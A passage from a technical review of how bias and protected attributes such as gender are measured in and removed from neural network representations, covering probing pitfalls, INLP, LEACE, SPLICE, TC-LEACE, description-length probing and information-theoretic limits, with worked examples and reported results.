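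There is some evidence that results on synthetic data carry over to photographs. GMBM, the best method on digits with two biased colours, was also the most accurate on COCO, where it reached about 83% to 84% on the unbiased measure. On CelebA, it beat the best competitor by up to 1.5 points on conflicting examples. These results all come from the paper that introduced GMBM, however, and they show little about how the other methods' rankings compare.

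Synthetic data can also explain a result on real data. Marcinkevičs, Ozkan and Vogt (2022), in *Debiasing Deep Chest X-Ray Classifiers using Intra- and Post-processing Methods*, propose two ways to debias a trained network. One removes the units that contribute most to the gap between groups, and the other briefly retrains the network to reduce the gap. Both worked well on most of their tables of personal data. When predicting income from census records, with sex as the protected attribute, both methods closed the gap in positive predictions, but balanced accuracy fell from 82% to 56% with one method and 66% with the other.

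Marcinkevičs and colleagues then varied the initial bias in simulated data. When it was high, the methods either lost a lot of accuracy or failed to reduce the bias. This fits the results on the census records, which had the largest initial gap of all their tables (32 percentage points), and on the chest X-rays. Both methods worked for an enlarged central chest area, where the gap between men and women was mild, but they left a considerable gap between ethnic groups for pneumonia, where the initial gap was larger. The researchers also mention overfitting to a small validation set as a possible cause of the pneumonia result. The simulation could show that a large initial bias is enough to make the methods fail, but not that it caused the failure on those patients.

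## What happens when the task label and the protected attribute are correlated?

When two labels usually agree, a probe can predict one of them by detecting the other. Suppose a company has CVs from 500 men and 500 women, and 400 of the men and 100 of the women are managers. Then 800 of the 1,000 people are male managers or female non-managers, so the task-attribute correlation κ is 0.8.

Suppose a debiasing method replaces each CV with a single number, +1 for managers and −1 for everyone else. As with Elazar and Goldberg's skewed tweets, a probe can predict gender with 80% accuracy from the task label alone, even though the number contains no information about gender beyond whether the person is a manager.

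It would be just as wrong to treat 80% as a pass. Add a second number that matches a person's gender 70% of the time, whatever their job. When the two numbers point to different genders, the job is the better guide, so the most accurate probe ignores the second number and still scores 80%. The representation now leaks gender, but the probe's accuracy hasn't changed. (Its log loss could fall from 0.72 to 0.65 bits, which is another reason to report more than accuracy.)

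### Balancing the probe's data

Elazar and Goldberg addressed this by balancing the probe's data. In this example, balancing means keeping all 200 people whose labels disagree and sampling 200 of the other 800, so each combination of job and gender has 100 people and the baseline is 50% again. A probe trained and tested on this sample scores 50% on the clean representation and 70% on the leaky one.

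The probe's training data needs to be balanced as well as its test data. A probe trained on all 1,000 people would learn to guess gender from the job, so on a balanced test set it would score 50% on both representations and miss the leak.

He and colleagues calculate how much the task label alone can reveal. If $\beta$ is the difference between the two groups' shares of positive task labels, the highest AUC that anyone can reach from the task label is

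$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\max} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{|\beta|}{2}$$

In the CV example, $\beta = 0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$ and the ceiling is 0.8. They prove that no probe can exceed this ceiling if the vectors reveal nothing about the attribute beyond what the task label does. A higher score therefore proves a leak, but there can also be a leak when the score is lower. On their chest X-rays, the diagnosis alone predicted whether a patient had a chest tube with an AUC of 0.886. After LEACE, an attack on the vectors reached only 0.804, so a comparison with the ceiling would have found no leak. But among patients with the same diagnosis, attackers still reached an AUC of 0.771, which shows that the vectors did leak information about the tube.

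### Why a probe uses task features it doesn't need

In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue that this problem undermines removal methods as well as tests. They trained encoders on data in which the attribute had the same value in every example, so it couldn't help with the task. Probes for the attribute scored about 50% on these encoders' vectors when κ was 0.5, but their accuracy rose with κ.

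One might expect a probe to use task features only when the attribute's own features are too weak. Kumar and colleagues prove that it can happen even when those features are good enough for perfect accuracy. Their lemma concerns a maximum-margin classifier, which puts its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. (Under mild conditions, logistic regression approaches the same solution if the classes are separable and training continues long enough.) It makes three assumptions:

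- The encoder is frozen, and its vectors are centred on zero and split neatly into task coordinates and attribute coordinates.
- A linear classifier can identify the attribute without any mistakes from the attribute coordinates alone.
- For the examples nearest to the boundary of the best such classifier, some linear combination of the task coordinates also predicts the attribute correctly.

Under these conditions, a maximum-margin probe trained on the whole vector always gives some weight to the task coordinates.

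The proof starts with the clean probe, which has weights $w$ on the attribute coordinates only. Let $\epsilon$ be a direction of length 1 in the task coordinates that predicts the attribute correctly for the nearest examples. Turn the weights slightly towards it, by an angle $\theta$:

$$w_\theta = \cos\theta\; w + \sin\theta\; \lVert w \rVert\, \epsilon$$

Turning the weight vector doesn't change its length. The attribute coordinates now contribute slightly less, but for small $\theta$ this reduction is proportional to $\theta^2$, while the gain from the task coordinates is proportional to $\theta$. A small enough turn therefore moves all the nearest examples further from the boundary. Examples that were already further away may move slightly closer, but they stay outside the original margin. The margin therefore grows, so the clean probe didn't have the largest possible margin.

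A version of the CV example with two coordinates makes this concrete:

| Group | People | Task coordinate | Gender coordinate | Task coordinate after one projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male managers | 400 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Female managers | 100 | 1 | −2 | 1.6 |
| Male non-managers | 100 | −1 | 2 | −1.6 |
| Female non-managers | 400 | −1 | −1 | −0.4 |

The sign of the gender coordinate identifies everyone's gender, and a probe that uses only this coordinate has a margin of 1. But a probe that gives the task coordinate half as much weight as the gender coordinate also classifies everyone correctly, with a margin of 1.34.

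The third assumption is less demanding than it looks because it involves only the few examples nearest to the boundary. If there are at least as many task coordinates as such examples, a suitable combination almost always exists, whatever the labels. So in a representation with hundreds of dimensions, the lemma may apply even when the task label and the protected attribute are unrelated.

### What happens to projection and adversarial removal

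The projection method INLP removes the direction its probe uses, so if the probe has mixed in task features, INLP will remove some of them too. In the example, it removes the direction $(1, 2)$, which changes the task coordinate from $t$ to $(4t - 2g)/5$, where $g$ is the gender coordinate. The table's last column shows the result. Before the projection, a classifier that uses only the task coordinate gave all managers a score of 1. With the same weights, it now gives male managers 0.4 and female managers 1.6, so its scores now depend on gender.

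Kumar and colleagues prove that this damage occurs in general under the lemma's assumptions, and that later projections can't repair it. In the extreme case where the probe relies only on task coordinates, the first projection damages the task information and leaves the attribute untouched. Every further projection along a new direction shortens the vectors, so enough rounds can destroy all the information in them.

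A second theorem covers adversarial removal with a linear encoder, task classifier and adversary. For example, a good encoder might output +1 for managers and −1 for everyone else, while a bad one adds 0.2 to those outputs for men and subtracts 0.2 for women. The bad encoder then outputs 1.2 for male managers, 0.8 for female managers, −0.8 for male non-managers and −1.2 for female non-managers. Each person's output has the same sign under both encoders, so an adversary that predicts gender from the sign is right 80% of the time with either, and its accuracy can't be used to tell them apart.

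Kumar and colleagues prove that a bad encoder of this kind can also give the task classifier a larger margin when attribute features would help classify the people nearest the task boundary. Under further assumptions about those people, the bad encoder also does better on the combined adversarial objective, so training would move away from the good encoder even if it started there.

Even after balancing, a probe that uses only the sign would be 50% accurate with both encoders, so it wouldn't expose the bad one. But among managers, an output of 1.2 always means a man and 0.8 always means a woman. It is safer to test separately within each task label, or to give the probe the task label as an extra input, as He and colleagues do. A linear probe with that input could identify everyone's gender from the bad encoder's outputs.

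### Number words and sentence length

Kumar and colleagues built a dataset called Synthetic-Text to see whether a removal method changes what a classifier relies on. It has 1,000 sentences of ten random words each. Some sentences consist of number words such as "fifteen" and "hundred", and the others of words such as "cloud" and "pencil". The task is to predict whether a sentence contains number words. The unwanted cue is length, which the researchers increase by adding the word "pad" ten times. They vary κ by changing how many sentences of each kind are long.

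Any sentence can be lengthened or shortened without changing its other words, so a classifier's reliance on length can be measured directly. The measure, ΔProb, is the change in the classifier's predicted probability when only the length changes.

They then ran a simple test that any removal method should pass. They trained a clean classifier, one that doesn't use the unwanted cue (here, length), on sentences that all had the same length label. Then they froze it and used INLP to remove length from its vectors. Since the classifier didn't use length, its predictions should have stayed the same.

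The classifier's task accuracy eventually fell to 50% at every value of κ, and it fell faster when κ was higher. Stopping INLP when task accuracy drops, as Ravfogel and colleagues had suggested, doesn't solve the problem. At κ = 0.8, accuracy first dropped after six or seven projections, and by then changing a sentence's length changed the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points. Stopping there would have left a classifier that relied on length more than the original did.

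Retraining the task classifier after every projection helped, but not enough. At κ = 0.8, ΔProb was still about 10 percentage points when accuracy first dropped. For κ above 0.8, accuracy eventually fell by more than 20% on Synthetic-Text and on two real datasets.

This result also affects amnesic probing, which erases an attribute from a model's vectors and treats a drop in task accuracy as evidence that the model used the attribute. Here the classifier hadn't used length, yet its accuracy collapsed when length was erased. If an attribute is correlated with the task, accuracy may drop only because the erasure damaged task features.

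Testing a clean classifier also needs care, because training on sentences of one length neither rewards nor penalises giving length some weight. In Synthetic-Text, ΔProb can show whether the classifier ignores length.

### A score for real data

For real datasets, where researchers can seldom change an attribute on its own, Kumar and colleagues propose a spuriousness score. It uses the minority groups, in which the task label and attribute disagree, because a classifier that relies on the attribute will make more mistakes there. If $\mathrm{Acc}_f$ is the classifier's accuracy on these groups and $\mathrm{Acc}^*$ is the accuracy of a clean classifier, the score is

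$$\psi(f) = \left| 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_f}{\mathrm{Acc}^*} \right|$$

For example, if a clean classifier correctly classifies 80% of female managers and male non-managers and the tested one correctly classifies 60%, the score is 0.25. Training a classifier on examples that all share one attribute value gives an estimate of $\mathrm{Acc}^*$.

On Synthetic-Text, the correlation between this score and ΔProb for classifiers trained with an adversary was 0.83 when 10% of the labels were wrong and 0.95 when 30% were wrong. These results are encouraging, but the published significance levels imply that each correlation comes from only about six points.

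The score also doesn't separate reliance on the attribute from general damage. A classifier that guesses at random doesn't use gender, but its 50% accuracy on the minority groups gives it a score of 0.375 in the example above. Reporting accuracy on the majority groups as well would help, since a classifier that relies on gender should do better on those than on the minority groups.

Kumar and colleagues used a language model called RoBERTa on three real datasets, with 10,000 examples from each. INLP started from clean classifiers again. For adversarial removal, they compared the spuriousness score with that of ordinary training:

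| Dataset | Task | Attribute | Accuracy after INLP, κ above 0.5 | Effect of the adversary on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence contradicts another | Negation words such as "never" | About 50% | Lower, but well above zero |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Whether a tweet mentioned a user | Gender | Below 60% | No significant reduction |
| Twitter-AAE | Sentiment | Race | Below 60% | No significant reduction |

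On MultiNLI, the probe's accuracy after adversarial training settled close to κ, the accuracy expected if the encoder has removed the attribute and kept the task. However, the spuriousness score showed that the classifier still used negation words. Adversarial training also raised the spuriousness score on both MultiNLI and Synthetic-Text when it started from a clean classifier, one that didn't rely on the unwanted cue.

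The theorems assume a frozen encoder and maximum-margin training, but the experiments don't depend on those assumptions. In the adversarial experiments on real text, for example, the encoder was trained together with the classifiers. A more important limit is that Kumar and colleagues tested only two older methods, though they conjecture that other probe-based methods will fail in similar ways. They also trained INLP's probes on data in which task and attribute were correlated. Ravfogel and colleagues had trained each probe in their biography experiments on people from a single profession, which removes this correlation. Doing the same might have prevented some of the damage that Kumar and colleagues found.

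### How strong correlation limits removal

Even a perfect method will lose accuracy if its predictions must be independent of gender in a population where gender and job are correlated. For example, if 80 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women are managers, independent predictions label the same share of each group as managers. If that share is 50%, at least 30 predictions are wrong in each group, so accuracy can't exceed 70%, and no other share allows higher accuracy.

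Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks*, prove a more general limit. Let $Z$ be the representation, $Y$ the task label and $S$ the attribute. Then

$$I(Z;Y) \le I(Z;S) + H(Y \mid S)$$

A representation $Z$ can't contain more information about the task label $Y$ than about $Y$ and the protected attribute $S$ together. That joint information is $I(Z;S) + I(Z;Y \mid S)$, and the second term can't exceed $H(Y \mid S)$, the uncertainty about the label that remains once the attribute is known. If removal succeeds completely, $I(Z;S)$ is zero, so the representation can contain at most $H(Y \mid S)$ of information about the label.

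The table below gives the limits for two balanced labels. Its last column shows the share of the data that remains after balancing, $2(1-\kappa)$.

| κ | Most task information after complete removal | Highest task accuracy after complete removal | Examples left after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 100% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 0.72 bits | 70% | 40% |
| 0.95 | 0.29 bits | 55% | 10% |
| 0.99 | 0.08 bits | 51% | 2% |
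| 1 | 0 bits | 50% | 0% |

The bound on information is fairly loose. At κ = 0.8, it allows 0.72 bits, which would be enough for about 95% accuracy, but the actual limit on accuracy is 70%. When κ is 1, the two labels are identical, so a representation with no information about the attribute is useless for the task. Balancing the probe's data is also impossible, because the minority groups, where the labels differ, are empty.

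Li and colleagues tested existing methods under strong bias. Earlier studies on Colored MNIST had used colour variances between 0.02 and 0.05. When Li and colleagues strengthened the bias by lowering the variance below 0.02, every method reached a breaking point, where its accuracy became statistically indistinguishable from that of ordinary training.

They also trained six methods to recognise blond hair in CelebA after removing every photograph of a blond man or a woman who wasn't blond. When tested on those exceptions, the methods were right 29% to 34% of the time, compared with 34% for ordinary training. Their vectors contained an estimated 0.55 to 0.57 nats of information about sex, against 0.57 for ordinary training. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) On census records where sex perfectly predicted income, no method was right about more than 1.5% of the exceptions. When sex predicted the label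 less strongly, the methods began to remove information about sex and to beat ordinary training.

The bound explains why the methods couldn't remove sex and still do the task on the training data, but not why they failed on the exceptions. A representation that recorded only hair colour would have satisfied the bound on the training data, where hair colour reveals sex, and would also have done well on the exceptions. The methods failed because a rule based on sex fits the training data as well as one based on hair colour. Similarly, when every colour in Colored MNIST matches its digit, a rule based on colour fits as well as one that recognises the digit. As Li and colleagues suggest, adding data from elsewhere could help.

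### Preserving what the task needs

Some researchers accept a loss of usefulness as the price of removal. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025), for example, defines its objective as reducing information about the attribute to almost nothing even if utility suffers. Others try to protect the task explicitly. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, propose a method called SPLICE, which later papers call SPLINCE. It looks for a matrix $P$ that satisfies two conditions:

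$$P\,\mathrm{Cov}(x, s) = 0, \qquad P\,\mathrm{Cov}(x, y) = \mathrm{Cov}(x, y)$$

The first condition is the one LEACE imposes, which guarantees linear guardedness. The second keeps the covariance between the vectors and the task label unchanged. SPLICE uses the matrix that changes the vectors least among those that satisfy both conditions. No matrix satisfies both if the two covariances point in the same direction, because $P$ would have to both remove and preserve that direction.

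SPLICE doesn't preserve more linear information about the task than LEACE does. In the CV example with two coordinates, the covariance with gender points along $(1, 2)$. Any method that removes only this direction leaves a single number, $2t - g$, and the methods differ only in where they put it and how they scale it. Holstege et al. prove that, in general, a linear classifier refitted without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) makes the same predictions after SPLICE as after LEACE. He et al. found a difference of at most 0.009 when they retrained linear classifiers on their X-ray vectors.

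The choice does matter when the classifier stays fixed or when retraining includes a penalty on large weights. Holstege and colleagues used such a penalty on *Bias in Bios*, with "professor" as the task and gender as the attribute. The more strongly the two were correlated in the training data, the more SPLICE outperformed LEACE on test data without the correlation, both overall and on the combination of job and gender with the worst performance.

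Holstege and colleagues also edited the last layer of Llama language models without retraining them. They wanted to remove stereotypes, such as the association between "plumber" and "he", but preserve facts, such as that a waitress is a woman. For Llama 2 7B, a one-unit increase in a profession's stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.59 before editing, 0.85 after LEACE and 0.79 after SPLICE, where 1 means no effect. The multiplier for the factual score was 15.7 before editing, 12.1 after LEACE and 24.3 after SPLICE. SPLICE protected the factual association better than LEACE, but made it stronger than it was before editing. On Llama 3 8B, the factual multiplier fell from 19.0 to 7.7 with LEACE and to 13.4 with SPLICE. They say that SPLICE sometimes fails in middle layers, and that they have no theory of when it will outperform LEACE.

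### Erasing within each task label

Both methods make the average vector the same for men and women, and this goal conflicts with a clean representation. In the representation that is +1 for managers and −1 for everyone else, the average is 0.6 for men and −0.6 for women, so it isn't linearly guarded. One way to make the averages equal is to subtract each gender's average from its members. Male managers then get 0.4 and female managers 1.6, so anyone who knows that a person is a manager can tell their gender from the number.

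He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable for linear scores. Suppose a score averages $a$ for managers and $b$ for non-managers, regardless of gender. Its average is then $0.8a + 0.2b$ for men and $0.2a + 0.8b$ for women. These are equal only if $a = b$, which means the score has the same average for managers and non-managers. The same argument works for any κ other than 0.5, and a similar one applies to full independence.

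A linear eraser therefore can't both achieve linear guardedness on correlated data and pass the clean-classifier test. Kumar and colleagues attribute INLP's failure to probes that use task features, but even a perfect eraser would have to change the clean classifier's scores. SPLICE has the same conflict because it imposes the same condition on the averages.

Other researchers had proposed a method for chest X-rays that is similar to the subtraction above. It uses each patient's attribute to subtract the part of the vector that the attribute predicts. When He and colleagues tried it, a neural network became better at detecting chest tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. Its AUC was 0.066 to 0.142 higher than with the original vectors, depending on the encoder.

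TC-LEACE makes the average vectors of the two attribute groups equal among people with the same task label, while allowing the groups' overall averages to differ. Fitting it requires both the task and attribute labels, but the result is a single formula that works on new vectors without any labels. The formula removes at most two directions, one for each value of the task label.

The results on the X-rays were:

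| AUC | Original vectors | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear model | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Chest tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

TC-LEACE recovered about three quarters of the diagnostic performance that a linear model lost with LEACE. A test on all patients would have ranked TC-LEACE as leakier, but here such a test mostly measures the association between chest tubes and the diagnosis. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the two methods leaked about equally.

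TC-LEACE's benefit depends on a strong correlation. On 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, most only weakly correlated, its overall advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. TC-LEACE also needs enough people in every group. Few patients without a collapsed lung had a chest tube, so the eraser had only about 100 examples to estimate one of its two directions in a 768-dimensional space. Because TC-LEACE equalises only averages, a nonlinear attacker can still recover much of the attribute, as the 0.767 result shows.

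## Does a model that behaves without bias also encode less of it?

A classifier can become much fairer without any change to the representations it uses. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) froze the language model RoBERTa and trained only a linear layer on top of it to predict professions from biographies. They measured the gap between men's and women's true positive rates in each profession. The gaps added up to 3.09 when they trained the layer on the original biographies, and to 1.62 when they trained it on equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

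Most debiasing methods also retrain the encoder, which can make the unwanted cue easier or harder to extract from its vectors. Experiments comparing models that behave with less bias to ordinary models have found both results.

### Training a model away from a shortcut

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, studied natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. In the usual training data, when all the words of the second sentence also appear in the first, the answer tends to be "implies". A model can exploit this overlap, but it will then wrongly conclude that "The judge thanked the clerk" implies "The clerk thanked the judge". The HANS challenge set consists of pairs with overlapping words, including many where the first sentence doesn't imply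 the second.

All the debiasing methods they compared use a second, weak model that is supposed to pick up the cue. In some versions its input is a short list of features, such as the share of words in common. In others it is a tiny version of BERT, or a full-size BERT trained on about 2,000 examples. One way to use the weak model is the debiased focal loss, which trains the main model with

$$-(1-p_b)^{\gamma}\,\log p_m$$

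where $p_b$ and $p_m$ are the probabilities that the weak and main models give to the correct answer. With $\gamma = 2$, an example has a weight of 0.01 if the weak model gives the correct answer a probability of 90%, and 0.81 if it gives it 10%. Another method, product of experts, multiplies the two models' probabilities during training and then uses the main model alone. A third, confidence regularisation, trains the main model to imitate a teacher whose predictions are made less confident wherever the weak model does well.

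Mendelson and Belinkov froze each trained model and trained linear probes to predict from its vectors whether a pair of sentences overlapped. They balanced the probing data, so the baseline was 50%. Accuracy was already 88.8% for the ordinary model, which left little room for comparison, so they also measured how quickly the probe learned.

### Counting the bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, treat probing as a communication problem. A sender has the vectors and their labels, and a receiver has only the vectors. The sender must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. A probe can help, because a label to which it assigns probability $q$ takes $-\log_2 q$ bits to send.

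The receiver doesn't have the trained probe, however. The online code gets round this by sending the labels in blocks. The first block goes out without any probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits per label for $K$ possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one. They retrain it on everything sent so far, encode another block, and continue until the receiver has all $n$ labels. Call the blocks $B_1, \dots, B_m$, and let $q_k$ be the probe trained on the first $k$ of them. The total is

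$$L_{\text{online}} = |B_1|\,\log_2 K + \sum_{k=2}^{m}\,\sum_{j \in B_k} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{k-1}(s_j \mid z_j)}$$

where $|B_1|$ is the number of labels in the first block, and $z_j$ and $s_j$ are the vector and label of example $j$. Compression is the cost without any probe divided by this total:

$$C = \frac{n \log_2 K}{L_{\text{online}}}$$

Suppose there are 1,000 biographies, half of them about women, and two encoders to compare:

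| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Nothing | 100 × 1 = 100 bits | 100 × 1 = 100 bits |
| 101 to 400 | First 100 | 300 × 0.5 = 150 bits | 300 × 0.9 = 270 bits |
| 401 to 1,000 | First 400 | 600 × 0.25 = 150 bits | 600 × 0.5 = 300 bits |
| Total | | 400 bits | 670 bits |
| Compression | | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Probes trained on all 1,000 biographies might reach 95% accuracy with either encoder. Compression is higher for encoder A because its probe needs fewer examples to reach that accuracy.

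Voita and Titov found description length more stable than accuracy. When they probed two layers of the language model ELMo for parts of speech, which layer had the higher accuracy depended on the random seed, but the same layer had a clearly shorter description length each time. On ELMo's basic word vectors, a probe was more accurate on the random tags of a control task than on the real tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but the random tags took 302,000 bits to send, compared with 173,000 for the real ones.

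Compression can be higher without the vectors containing more information. For two balanced labels, a compression of $C$ shows that the vectors contain at least $1 - 1/C$ bits about each label, apart from sampling error. They could contain the full bit at any value of $C$, in a form that is easier or harder for the probe to learn.

### Better predictions and a more visible cue

These are some of Mendelson and Belinkov's results on MultiNLI. "Hard cases" are the HANS pairs where the first sentence doesn't imply the second. In the subsequence cases, the shared words come in the same order, as in "The clerk near the judge slept" and "The judge slept".

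| Model | Overlap: compression | Overlap: hard cases | Subsequence: compression | Subsequence: hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT before task training | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary training | 3.2 | 38.9% | 3.2 | 6.5% |
| Product of experts, tiny weak model trained first | 3.6 | 63.5% | 3.9 | 13.2% |
| Focal loss, tiny weak model trained alongside | 4.9 | 74.0% | 4.7 | 57.6% |

On this dataset, all eight debiased models did better than the ordinary one on the hard cases, and all eight had higher compression. For overlap, the average code length per label fell from about 0.31 bits in the ordinary model to 0.20 in the last model in the table, while the probe's accuracy rose only from 88.8% to 93.0%.

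Mendelson and Belinkov also report that models that improved more on the hard cases tended to have a larger increase in compression. The correlation for subsequences was 0.626, but with eight models, a correlation that high would arise by chance about one time in ten. They calculated seven such correlations across three datasets. Six are positive, but none is significant at the 5% level by itself. The negative correlation, −0.257, was for negation words on MultiNLI, where compression rose even in models that did no better on the hard test set.

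Their evidence that debiasing itself raises compression is stronger. When they kept the focal loss and increased $\gamma$ from 1 to 4, compression rose for both kinds of overlap. Probing results for nine ordinary linguistic properties, such as tense and sentence length, mostly changed little after debiasing, so the models hadn't become richer in every respect. But compression didn't always rise on SNLI, another inference dataset. Confidence regularisation, for example, raised accuracy on the hard overlap cases from 48.4% to 62.0%, while compression fell from 4.6 to 4.2.

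### Gender in biographies

Orgad and colleagues found a different pattern when they trained RoBERTa itself on versions of the biographies. Oversampling repeats examples until each profession has as many women as men, and subsampling drops examples to the same end. Scrubbing deletes names and gendered words. They then froze each encoder, refitted its final layer on the original, unbalanced biographies, and measured the gaps again:

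| Training biographies | Compression of gender | Sum of gaps | Sum of gaps after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 2.39 | 2.48 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 2.15 | 2.59 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 1.60 | 2.16 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 2.02 | 1.99 |

Before refitting, compression is a poor guide to the gaps. Subsampling gave the smallest gaps, yet its compression was not significantly lower than with the original data. After refitting, the four rows have the same order on both measures. Across all of Orgad and colleagues' training runs, compression explained 5% of the variation in the summed gaps before refitting and 45% afterwards. For DeBERTa, a similar language model, it explained only 20% after refitting. Orgad and colleagues call debiasing superficial if a refitted layer can restore the bias, and they suggest using compression to detect superficial debiasing before anyone reuses a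 model.

Compression predicted bias much better in a second task, coreference, which involves working out whom a pronoun refers to. The researchers measured bias as the difference in F1 score between sentences that fit a stereotype, such as a female secretary, and sentences that contradict it. Adding a copy of each training example with the genders swapped lowered this difference from 6.6 to 2.3 points, and compression from 1.98 to 1.50. Across all the coreference models, compression explained 82% of the variation in the difference. This is weaker evidence than it appears because the models fall into two clusters. Those trained with swapped copies had much lower compression and smaller differences than the rest. The probe's target, the stereotypical gender of a profession, is also much closer to the measured behaviour than the gender of a biography's subject is.

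*BLIND* also reports a fall in extractability, using the same focal loss that had raised it for word overlap. Its auxiliary model takes the main model's vectors and predicts either the person's demographic group or, if there are no such labels, whether the main model will answer correctly. Training then gives less weight to the examples on which the auxiliary model is confident and right. The researchers probed BERT for race after training it to predict sentiment from tweets, and for gender after training it to predict professions from biographies. As $\gamma$ increased, compression tended to fall, with some noise, even in the version trained without demographic labels.

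On tweets, training with race labels cut the typical gap in true positive rates from 26.7 to 12.4 points, while training without them cut it only to 24.0. On biographies, training without demographic labels left the typical gap unchanged at about 14 points but improved other fairness measures. So when protected information was harder to extract, predictions were fairer on some measures but not on others.

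### Why the results might differ

The probe is unlikely to explain why the results for word overlap and gender differ, because Orgad and colleagues used a linear probe with Mendelson and Belinkov's code and the same block sizes. A correlation between cue and task is also an unlikely explanation, because Orgad and colleagues balanced gender within each profession in their test data, and Mendelson and Belinkov found the same trends when they probed examples with each task label separately. But both studies used linear probes, so neither can show whether training added information, removed it, or only changed its form.

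The kind of cue probably matters more. Judging whether one sentence implies another involves comparing their words, while a person's gender is irrelevant to which profession a biography describes. Ordinary task training raised the compression of word overlap in BERT from 1.9 to 3.2 and lowered the compression of gender in RoBERTa from 10.1 to 4.1, so debiasing may partly strengthen an effect that task training already had. But oversampling doubled the compression of gender, so the kind of cue can't be the whole explanation.

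The training method must therefore matter as well. Scrubbing deletes the most obvious evidence of gender from the text, so the encoder gets less training in representing it. Oversampling keeps that evidence and repeats the biographies of the rarer group, which, as Orgad and colleagues suggest, may encourage the model to learn connections between gender and profession. *BLIND* suggests that its results differ from Mendelson and Belinkov's because those two modelled the biased features explicitly. That can't be quite right, since their largest increases in compression came from using a tiny BERT, for which they didn't specify any features. A more promising explanation is that their auxiliary model predicts the task label from superficial evidence, whereas the one in *BLIND* predicts the demographic group or the main model's success.

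It's also possible that a model has to represent a cue in order to discount it. Suppose an encoder computes a useful feature that the cue has contaminated, so that its value is $t + c$, where $t$ is the true signal and $c$ the cue. If a second coordinate holds $c$, the final layer can subtract it:

$$(t + c) - c = t$$

The predictions no longer depend on the cue, but a probe can recover it perfectly from the second coordinate. A model like this uses the cue to avoid being biased, so if someone tries to debias it by setting that coordinate to zero, the output becomes $t + c$ and the bias comes back.

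Mendelson and Belinkov's results fit this account but don't establish it. They didn't run a direct test, such as erasing information about word overlap from the debiased models and checking whether their accuracy on the hard cases falls.

*Aligned but Blind* (2025) provides some related evidence from language models. It compared a base model with an aligned version, which had been trained further to make its answers more acceptable. Alignment reduced agreement with openly racist statements. But when the models matched the words "black" and "white" with pleasant or unpleasant words, alignment raised the share of unpleasant words matched with "black" from 64.1% to 91.4%, where 50% would be neutral. The paper attributes this to the aligned model treating the two words as colours, so that nothing prompts it to avoid the association. When the prompts included racial names, which make the subject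 clear, the figure was 38.5%, which is closer to neutral but below it.

### Encoded without being used

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) reports the experiments that Belinkov cites on properties useless for a task. In one, the researchers trained inference models on sentence pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, then probed the models for tense on other sentences. For one architecture, the probe was 82.8% accurate, against a baseline of 50%. It was 82.9% accurate for a model trained on the same number of ordinary examples.

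Much of this information came from the models' pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, accuracy for the same architecture dropped to about 63%. That is still above chance, and whether the training data varied in tense again made almost no difference.

Holding a property constant is an imperfect control, as with the sentences of one length in Synthetic-Text, and the researchers' synthetic experiment is cleaner. The model had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. The researchers inserted a *c* at a random later position in a random half of the strings. Relying on the *c* could only hurt the model, but probes could still tell from the vectors whether a string contained one, well above chance. Smaller encoders kept less of this information while doing the task equally well, which suggests that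 encoders keep it partly because they have spare capacity. Bigger probes did not necessarily find more of it.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, introduced the erasure test of that name. They used INLP to remove six linguistic properties from BERT's last layer and then had BERT predict words, which it did with about 94% accuracy before any removal. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. These are four of the properties:

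| Property | Baseline | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 31.8% | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 86.1% | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 11.4% | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, but removing that information did not harm word prediction. Removing part-of-speech information harmed it a lot, far more than removing random directions did. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because INLP removed 738 of the 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random did nearly as much harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, though six is a very small sample for a correlation.

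As a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct labels for the removed property and retrained its output layer. If INLP had removed only that property, this should have restored the model's accuracy. It did for part of speech, where accuracy recovered to 97.3%, but for grammatical relations it recovered only to 73.8%, so INLP had removed other information as well.

The experiments with number words and sentence length showed that removing a property can damage even a classifier that ignores it, so a drop in accuracy is weak evidence that a model uses the property. Finding no drop is more informative, but only about the information that the method removed, at one layer. BERT might have used phrase boundaries at an earlier layer or in a nonlinear form. The result also depended on whether the word to be predicted was hidden from BERT. When it was, as in BERT's original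 training, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%.

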